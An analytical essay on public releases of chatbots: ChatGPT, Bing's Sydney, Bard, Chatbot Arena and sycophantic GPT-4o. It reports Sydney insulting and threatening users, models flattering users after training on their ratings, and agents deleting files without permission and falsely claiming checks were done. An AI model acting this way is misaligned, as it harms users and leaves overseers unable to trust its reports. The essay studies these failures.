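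### An older model that could now hold a conversation

ChatGPT began as a public research demo. OpenAI (2022) released it to the general public "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) quotes.

Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was old. OpenAI built it from GPT-3.5, a family of language models it had finished training early in 2022. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. One of them, Jan Leike, said developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Another, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, said ChatGPT did not score very differently from those models on standard benchmarks.

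OpenAI had added training in conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. OpenAI then selected messages the model had written, had it generate several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored the chatbot's replies, and further training made high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

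Meta had also trained a reward model for BlenderBot 3x, but only after the public had talked to the earlier version. OpenAI did this work before launch, so ChatGPT was already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests when the public first used it. Galactica was a base model and had not been trained to do either.

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Forbes, as quoted by Willison, reported that Altman and others shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialized tools, then changed their minds in November when those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Some employees had just watched Galactica fail and wanted to wait for GPT-4, the next model, or at least for something more polished. Others feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. Schulman and Altman, who wanted to put AI in people's hands quickly, prevailed.

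### What OpenAI tested

ChatGPT's first outside testers were about 50 friends and relatives of the staff. Nick Turley, who ran the product, emailed each of them daily, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Only about 10% used the chatbot every day, but two friends who ran companies talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as an early sign that some people would find it hard to give up.

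Two weeks before the launch, the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and focused on red-teaming. Christina Kim, a researcher, recalled that most of the system existed by then but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users with early access sent comments.

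"Everybody" must be an exaggeration. The Atlantic reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that ChatGPT had launched, according to an extract in Willison (2023). Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member at the time, testified in 2026 that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision either, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Staff may well have attacked the model without knowing when it would be released to the public, but this was hardly a company-wide safety review.

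The team judged the results by comparing ChatGPT with what was already available. Schulman worried most that it made things up. Other language models did too, so he thought ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it was more factual and safer than they were. It did seem a bit better on both counts in what he called OpenAI's "limited evaluations". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the testers had found some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 also produced them. She said "it felt fine" for a research preview.

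One weakness of this standard is that it compares the models and ignores who uses them. GPT-3.5 had reached the public mainly through developers, who had to write software around it and presumably knew something about its faults. ChatGPT showed much the same text to schoolchildren and lawyers. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 replies, its owner can reasonably worry more once it sends millions of replies a day, even if the rate hasn't changed.

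### Faults listed in advance

OpenAI acknowledged several faults when it announced ChatGPT. The model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. It could reply that it didn't know something, then answer correctly when the user reworded the question. It guessed what unclear questions meant instead of asking. It was wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It sometimes followed harmful instructions, although a safety classifier warned about or blocked some of the worst material.

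The company gave three reasons why it couldn't easily train the model to stop producing nonsense. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it could have answered. Training it to imitate people's answers can also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, and the trainer doesn't know what that is. If a trainer writes down the year a small town got its railway, and the model has never encountered that date, it may learn to give years confidently whether or not it has learned them.

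Users could report bad replies, as well as harmless text that the safety classifier flagged and harmful text that it missed. OpenAI ran a contest for the best reports, with prizes of up to $500 in credit for using its models. It borrowed the idea from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. OpenAI was particularly interested in reports of harm that arose in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke the chatbot. Asking the public for these was sensible because a company's own staff can imitate an attacker much more easily than they can imitate a stranger with a real problem.

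### A million users in five days

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract many users. In a poll on the company's chat system, most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues told someone who suggested a million that this was wildly optimistic. The Atlantic described a betting pool on the first week in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts don't quite agree, but ChatGPT exceeded even the highest guess, passing a million users within five days.

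Users in Japan crashed the ChatGPT site within hours of its launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Estimates of its audience two months later range from more than 30 million users, according to The Verge, to 100 million a month, according to analysts at the bank UBS. It had 300 million weekly users by December 2024 and, according to Willison, 800 million by its third anniversary.

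The low forecasts shaped OpenAI's preparations. Turley had expected to go home for the holidays and then look at what people wanted from an assistant. He said he wouldn't have launched just before the break if he had known what was coming. A plan to read the feedback in January would have been adequate for 50,000 testers, but OpenAI got a thousand times that number and had to improvise.

### How the feedback reached later models

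In the weeks after launch, Agarwal and her colleagues collected the worst replies that people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and users had reported others to the company privately.

Many were jailbreaks, tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Agarwal said OpenAI added these to its training data so that later versions would resist them, and to its tests to check whether they did. The researchers also had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Leike thought this would make jailbreaking much harder but wasn't sure it would ever go away.

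Within weeks, OpenAI also began issuing updates in response to ordinary complaints, such as that the chatbot was too wordy. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the company said that it had used feedback from ChatGPT users to train that model too, and that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 in internal tests of factual accuracy and of refusing forbidden requests. GPT-4 was also more advanced in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the users contributed. Meta's tests of BlenderBot 3x, though limited, came much closer to isolating the value of the public's conversations.

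ChatGPT's makers said the public discovered few new kinds of failure. Leike and Agarwal both said they had known about jailbreaking before the launch. Agarwal said the publicity made known problems urgent. This may have been its main effect. Schulman, however, admitted underestimating how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT". He thought OpenAI could have collected better training data if it had foreseen this. Testing by a few dozen friends and relatives of San Francisco technology workers probably would not have revealed this interest.

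### From free preview to paid product

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Opened ChatGPT as a free research preview |
| December 2022 | Began updating it in response to users |
| February 2023 | Introduced ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription |
| March 2023 | Let developers pay to build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| December 2024 | Introduced a $200 monthly subscription |
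| By spring 2026 | Ran advertisements in ChatGPT |

No single step ended the research preview. OpenAI kept a free version and continued to collect feedback, and the underlying faults remained. In Heaven's interview, published in early March 2023, Agarwal said that "ChatGPT is a product now that we have the API", meaning the service for developers. Leike wanted OpenAI to "make it clear this is not a finished product". Both descriptions were fair, but OpenAI couldn't expect customers paying $20 a month to treat ChatGPT as an experiment.

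The speed was partly due to money. A free chatbot with tens of millions of users is expensive to run, as Stanford had found on a much smaller scale with Alpaca. OpenAI had also just signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft. By late 2024 ChatGPT was bringing in about $4 billion, according to The Verge, though OpenAI was still losing money.

OpenAI's early plans for ChatGPT didn't last. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that there was no current plan to raise prices. Days later, OpenAI introduced the $200 subscription, though it kept the $20 one. When asked about advertising, Turley replied, "We don't care about how much time you spend on ChatGPT." By March 2026, The Information was reporting on how the first advertisements were performing. Inside OpenAI, "low-key research preview" had become a running joke, which employees printed on laptop stickers.

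Turley also said that ChatGPT's errors became a serious problem as its audience changed. Early users were comfortable with its limits and would double-check its answers. Most people aren't engineers, he said, and should be able to rely on it like any other tool, but "we're not there yet". By then, people had cited information it had made up in court filings.

### Why did ChatGPT survive when Galactica didn't?

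ChatGPT launched 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo, and it invented facts as Galactica had. OpenAI never voluntarily withdrew it, although critics complained about its accuracy and bias, many schools banned it, and Italy's privacy regulator briefly forced it offline there in 2023.

Meta had advertised a model that could write scientific articles, while OpenAI offered a chatbot and listed its faults. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's makers, told Heaven that the team "didn't want to oversell it". Chartier-Edwards and colleagues blame Galactica's fate on a similar gap between promise and performance. This difference in claims is probably part of the answer, but it can't explain why people stayed so forgiving later, when OpenAI was promoting ChatGPT heavily and charging for it.

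The difference in training has the most direct evidence. OpenAI's announcement compared how ChatGPT and an earlier model, InstructGPT, answered a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that "he was very excited to be here". ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. Galactica's users had exploited the same tendency to accept false premises to get papers on eating crushed glass. OpenAI chose the example, and ChatGPT accepted plenty of other false premises. But Agarwal's remark that users had to try "convoluted methods" to get something terrible suggests that embarrassing screenshots took more work than they had with Galactica, where typing in a silly title was enough.

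Turley's description of tolerant early users supports the explanation that the audience mattered, although he was not a neutral witness. The uses also differed. A limerick doesn't need to be true, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but an invented reference wastes a scientist's time. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how the two audiences reacted to the same mistake.

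Ross Taylor of the Galactica team offered people's distrust of Meta as an explanation. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since Meta's BlenderBot 3 had survived its own scandal a few months earlier.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had no reason to withdraw ChatGPT. Within five days it had a million users and an overloaded website, which showed that people wanted it despite its faults. Galactica was online for three days, had a team of eight overstretched people, and got mostly bad publicity. This doesn't show that ChatGPT did less harm, because companies decide whether to withdraw their own demos, and success makes that decision easier to avoid.

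### Bing loses its temper

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model newer than ChatGPT's, later identified as an early version of GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that people could sign up for a limited preview, which Microsoft expected to extend to millions within weeks. Two weeks later, the company said it had let in more than a million people from 169 countries.

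Microsoft was announcing a change to one of its main products, not a public research demo. It used the word "preview" to mean that the product wasn't quite ready.

Users soon found that the chatbot could insult them, sulk and insist that it was right when it was wrong. The best-known case was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, which left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", according to Mollman (2023). The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine, said it loved Roose and told him that he wasn't happily married.

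Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. Jordi Ribas, a vice president in charge of search, wrote that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model", making its answers less accurate or giving them an unintended tone. This fits how language models work. They continue the text they are given, and after an hour of arguing, most of that text is an argument. An angry reply is then likely, and each one makes another more likely.

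On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it kept loosening them after that. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now replied that it preferred "not to continue this conversation".

Capping the length of chats was a crude fix, but Microsoft could apply it quickly without understanding exactly what had gone wrong. The cap also cut off a use that the company had just welcomed, since people who used Bing for "social entertainment" presumably wanted more than five exchanges. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* quotes a Microsoft post of February 15 in which the company called this use a success in an area "we didn't fully envision".

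### The complaint from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar argument that Yusuf Mehdi, who headed Microsoft's consumer marketing, made to Axios: "You have to get it out and test it with people."

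A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, using earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft also ran trials in Indonesia.

On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. Mollman (2023) describes the complaint in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*. When Gupta threatened to report Sydney, it answered that nobody would listen, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, Sydney called this "a futile and desperate attempt".

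The chatbot was roughly right about how a complaint would fare. According to Semafor, the representative who answered wasn't sure what the post meant and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The posts drew little attention until Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, pointed them out the following February.

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, couldn't confirm that Sydney's replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those that Roose and others got. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta also swore at the chatbot and grew more aggressive as the argument went on. That makes the case more informative, because the same kind of long, hostile conversation caused trouble after the launch.

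Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Even if the team had found every complaint, it would have seen only a small part of the problem. BlenderBot 3's users flagged at most about 4% of its inappropriate messages. If Sydney's users complained at the same rate, two forum posts would imply about 50 bad episodes. The real number could have been far higher, because writing a forum post takes much more effort than pressing a button, which was all BlenderBot 3's users had to do.

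Scott was right that a laboratory might miss this, but only because of how laboratories usually test. Google's crowdworkers, for example, had stopped their conversations with LaMDA after 5 to 10 turns. Microsoft could have tested for the problem by paying 20 people to argue with Sydney for an afternoon. Brad Smith, the company's president, said its experts had studied the technology's potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Parakhin said the team had concentrated on such things as accuracy and security. Those are reasonable priorities for a search engine, but they don't cover how a chatbot responds when a user loses patience.

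### Did Microsoft skip a safety review?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and had used them on models including GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4.

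In May 2026 a second former employee, Rosie Campbell, supported Kokotajlo's account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Campbell, who had worked on the company's preparations for more advanced AI, said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted safety procedures that the companies could be relied on to follow. TechCrunch reports that the episode was one of the concerns that led OpenAI's board of directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

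Campbell's testimony makes it more likely than not that Microsoft skipped the review, but it doesn't establish which model insulted Gupta. Microsoft might have been testing several at once, and it had run Sydney on older models for two years. If GPT-4 wrote those replies, the trial in India had exposed the same fault that embarrassed Microsoft in February. Replies from an older model would still have been a warning about how chatbots behave when provoked, but a less specific one.

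OpenAI itself may have given Microsoft a clearer warning. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told Microsoft about the risk of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Windows Central had concluded in February that Microsoft either didn't know how its chatbot behaved or was negligent in releasing it. If the Journal's report was right, Microsoft knew at least something about the risk.

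### When a warning doesn't reach anyone

Microsoft had missed a different kind of problem with Tay. According to Peter Lee, the company hadn't foreseen the attack, and more varied testers might have helped. Schulman's surprise about politics was similar. In such cases a lab needs more people to try the chatbot, or people who want different things from it.

Microsoft tested Bing in a country with hundreds of millions of internet users, and somebody found the fault and wrote down how to reproduce it. But the support representative apparently didn't know what Sydney was, and the people who did know weren't reading the forum. More testers wouldn't have helped much, because their posts would have gone unread too. Microsoft needed someone to go through complaints who had the authority to delay a launch.

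Microsoft didn't initially reveal that it had tested Sydney in India. If it had disclosed the test, outsiders such as Schmidt might have found the complaints before February. Semafor argued that Microsoft should have done so under its own transparency principle. It also argued that Microsoft's executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for forgetting, after Tay, that chatbots tend to misbehave when provoked.

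### Google's experiment

ChatGPT alarmed Google, which had limited its public demos of LaMDA to narrow tasks such as talking about dogs and making lists. Google announced Bard, a general-purpose chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. It called Bard an experimental service and at first gave access only to selected outside testers.

Bard embarrassed Google before the public could try it. An advertisement showed Bard answering that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, although another telescope had done so in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT had made thousands of worse mistakes without such an effect. Agarwal told Heaven that a single false statement had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect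 search engines to be right.

Google then asked its employees to test Bard, and Pichai later thanked 80,000 of them. This was more than a thousand times the size of ChatGPT's trial among friends and relatives. Staff seem to have found the faults. Bloomberg reported that April that one tester had called Bard "a pathological liar", and that another had asked Google not to launch it in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Bard had also given employees dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving.

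According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai responded that she had referred the matter to senior executives, and that they had decided a limited experimental launch was acceptable with stronger safeguards and warnings. Google knew more about Bard's faults than Microsoft apparently knew about Sydney's hostile behavior, and it went ahead partly because it was calling the launch "experimental". Agarwal had used the term "research preview" in much the same way.

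Bard opened on March 21 to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Google warned them that Bard might display inaccurate or offensive information. It also limited the number of exchanges in each conversation, probably with Bing in mind. In May it dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries. In February 2024, 11 months after the launch, it renamed the chatbot Gemini and added a paid version.

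### What the labels came to mean

Companies have since used "preview" for very different kinds of release. In August 2025 Microsoft gave some customers a "private preview", or closed trial, of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, contrasts this caution with Microsoft's quick adoption of an earlier Grok model that May.

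In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, as a research preview for customers who paid $200 a month. ChatGPT, its 2022 research preview, had been free, and OpenAI said the purpose was to get feedback from the public. Paying customers still send feedback, but they have chosen the model because they expect it to be better than the free one, so a lab will learn less from them about how everybody else would use it.

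Google kept using the label "experimental" for new versions of Gemini. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label in March 2025 and offered it to free users within days. When TechCrunch asked why there was no report on the model's safety tests, Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Google published a first, fairly thin report in mid-April, about three weeks after the public started using the model.

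## Which open trials survive, and what do they measure?

Labs can still show the public unreleased chatbots through Chatbot Arena, a voting site where companies enter models under code names and visitors judge the answers without knowing who made them. Researchers have also offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Anthropic once opened a deliberately strange version of Claude for one day. Arena's votes mostly measure which answers people prefer, and the published conversations show how people use a chatbot, but neither measures safety well.

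### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in early 2026, simply Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, describes how a visit to the site works. The visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models chosen by the site answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so people can't simply vote for a brand they like.

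*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the first 240,000 votes agreed well with experts' judgments. By mid-2026 the total had passed 82 million votes, according to Arena.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, π, and estimates the chance that chatbot i beats chatbot j as:

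P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose A wins three quarters of its votes against B, and B wins two thirds of its votes against C. If C has a strength of 1, B must have 2 and A must have 6. A should therefore beat C in 6/7 of votes, or about 86%, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

Arena converts these strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A would lead B by 191 points. Neighbors on the real leaderboard are usually much closer, and a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes.

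### Testing under code names

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. A model qualifies if nobody outside its maker can download it or use it through a public service. Under the version of the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the model gets an anonymous label and stays up until it has at least 1,000 votes or its maker withdraws it. Arena then tells the maker the result privately and gives it conversation data to help improve the model.

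Every pair of models compared must include at least one public model, and no more than 80% of pairs can include an unreleased one. Members of the public test these unreleased models, in what companies often call pre-release testing.

Testing a chatbot under a code name gives a company much of what a public demo offers, with less risk of embarrassment. If Microsoft had tested Sydney this way, a screenshot of it insulting someone would not have carried Microsoft's name. But the code name also keeps the public from knowing which company to complain to.

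*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, describes several similar tests on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models. Pony Alpha appeared there in February 2026 and turned out to be an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5. Hunter Alpha, from Xiaomi, followed in March, and Elephant Alpha, from Ant, in April. Alibaba entered a video model called HappyHorse on Artificial Analysis's voting site and said the model was its own several days after it reached first place.

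Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, and four days later no company had claimed it. Developers used it to fix code while others studied its error messages for clues to its maker. The article calls this anonymity a form of marketing, which seems right, since curiosity gets people to try a model from a company they might otherwise ignore. Arena's votes measure which answer people think looks better, whereas a developer who uses a model on OpenRouter to repair a program finds out whether the program works.

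### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most serious criticism of Arena, examined about 2 million votes involving 243 models and concluded that a few large companies had an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's main site shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main site, and university labs had none. A company could test many versions, publish the score of the one it released and keep the others secret.

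Singh and colleagues tested how much luck could affect a score by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. A company that published only the better score would have ranked four places higher without improving its model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that both scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that tests many versions can take advantage of that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

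LMArena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new visitors vote. Singh and colleagues reported much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. A summary gave about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gave about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena has the stronger argument. The advantage from luck is probably real but small, and it matters mainly because so many models have similar scores.

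New votes can't remove the advantage of choosing a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models scored between them. LMArena doesn't see this as a problem because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes.

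Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena that it had customized to please voters, but people could download only a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version and promised to change its rules.

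Companies can also train their models on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of data and compared it with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. It won 23.5% of the comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena conversations, 42.7% when they made up 30% of it, and 49.9% when they made up 70%. With the largest share of Arena data, its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

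LMArena replied that a language model had judged those answers, so the experiment didn't show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but the basic result is still believable because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

LMArena and the researchers also disagreed about how much of the voting involved open models, which anyone can download. LMArena said the researchers had put the share at 8.8%, when it was actually 40.9%. But the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper gives another 29.7% for models whose makers release the weights (the trained parameters) but not everything else. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

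LMArena denied having a secret policy and cited its March 2024 rules, which did allow anonymous tests. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company may test several models, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear. The 2026 rules state this clearly, and they label a previously anonymous model's score as preliminary until enough new people have voted.

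Arena hasn't adopted its critics' main recommendation, to publish every score, or their suggested limit of about three private versions at a time, so a lab can still test 20 versions privately and publish only one score.

Arena also has a financial reason to keep the labs happy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluations were generating revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, but they can't check the private scores.

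### Can voters judge safety?

A vote shows which answer somebody liked better. The voter may not notice an invented reference, and someone trying to get harmful instructions will presumably vote for the model that supplies them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest or safe.

Arena has tried to correct for this. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes, and in October it published an Alignment Index covering 90,000 sessions in which 27 models carried out tasks for users. According to IT之家, the index measures whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a job. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

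This comes much closer to measuring safety in ordinary use. But it covers accidents that happen while a model is working for someone, so it provides little evidence of how much the same model would help a person who wanted to do harm.

### Free access in exchange for conversations

Meta collected conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it had built itself. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) instead offered the public free access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and published the conversations of people who agreed to share them. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demos.

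The other large collection from the period, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), came from Chatbot Arena and a demo of Vicuna, a chatbot the same team had built from Meta's Llama.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1 million |
| Models | Mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 different models |
| Why people came | Free use of ChatGPT | Often to test or compare models |
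| Distinctive topics | Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | Chemistry |

WildChat's users had to opt in, which is a clearer form of consent than the pre-ticked box on BlenderBot 3's website. However, they had a strong reason to agree, because WildChat gave them free access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was charging for it in ChatGPT. A user who pasted in a colleague's email could also give away information the colleague had never agreed to share.

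The researchers recorded each user's country and state, and a scrambled version of their internet address. The scrambled address lets others link conversations that may come from the same person without seeing the real address. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains less of this background information, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out, although its conversations came from up to 210,000 addresses. Arena says it uses software to remove personal details before it shares any data.

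Neither collection is a representative sample of chatbot users. Hugging Face's visitors are probably more technical than most. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for exploring both collections, identifies the clusters of Midjourney and chemistry conversations and describes WildChat as generally more creative in style. Such specific clusters may come from a fairly small number of heavy users.

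The collections also contain different kinds of bad behavior. Zhao and colleagues found a wider variety of potentially toxic uses in WildChat than in the other datasets they examined. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that sessions in LMSYS-Chat-1M tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts, because many visitors were testing the models. Insults typed to test a model don't indicate how often people insult a chatbot they rely on for work.

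Researchers have to decide which conversations count as ordinary. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering the full range of how people use AI, but it analyzes only the English conversations, leaving out those labeled adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. That makes sense in a study of how chatbots fail well-meaning users, but a lab checking a model's safety would want the excluded conversations.

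A later version, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025, but its last year is less reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found enormous spikes in the number of conversations per day, attributed most of them to activity that wasn't really conversation, and excluded everything from September 2024 onward. Free access to an expensive model presumably attracts people who want to use it in automated software.

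WildChat is still the better guide to ordinary use, since its visitors didn't come to vote. Labs can also use its published conversations in deployment simulations long after the models in them are out of date.

### Demos that were meant to close

Anthropic opened Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 and closed it after 24 hours. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison (2024) posted a recipe it wrote that included pouring melted chocolate over the bridge.

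Anthropic's researchers had been studying "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts. They found one that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When they turned up its strength, the model began to mention the bridge in reply to almost anything. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that they changed the activity inside the model directly, rather than telling it to pretend or training it on extra examples.

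The demo's stated goal was to let people see what this kind of research could do. The announcement didn't ask for ratings or fault reports, so the demo didn't measure preference or ordinary use. It was good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote, because anyone could ask an unrelated question and see the model mention the bridge.

Anthropic suggested that the same technique could adjust features related to deception or dangerous code, and might eventually make models safer. The demo offers only limited support for this, because an obsession with a bridge is obvious within a sentence or two, whereas a user who chatted with a model for a day couldn't easily tell whether it had become less deceptive.

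A planned closing date also affects how people see the end of a demo. Meta had to explain why it withdrew Galactica after three days, but nobody expected Golden Gate Claude to last, and its strange answers were the attraction. Public contests that test safeguards against misuse, such as the Anthropic contest Willison describes, also run for a limited time, and they measure safety much more directly.

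## Can past conversations replace a public trial?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people. The company had already tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it. OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The forecasts are useful for fairly common faults in ordinary chat, but much less useful for rare harms or problems that develop over many messages. A lab can make them only if people have already used an earlier model.

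### The update that flattered its users

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT had used since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

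Researchers call this fault sycophancy. The updated model praised people too readily, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By then, many of them were asking it for very personal advice.

OpenAI traced the fault to training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

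The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to staff who talked to it at length | Slightly off, according to some testers |
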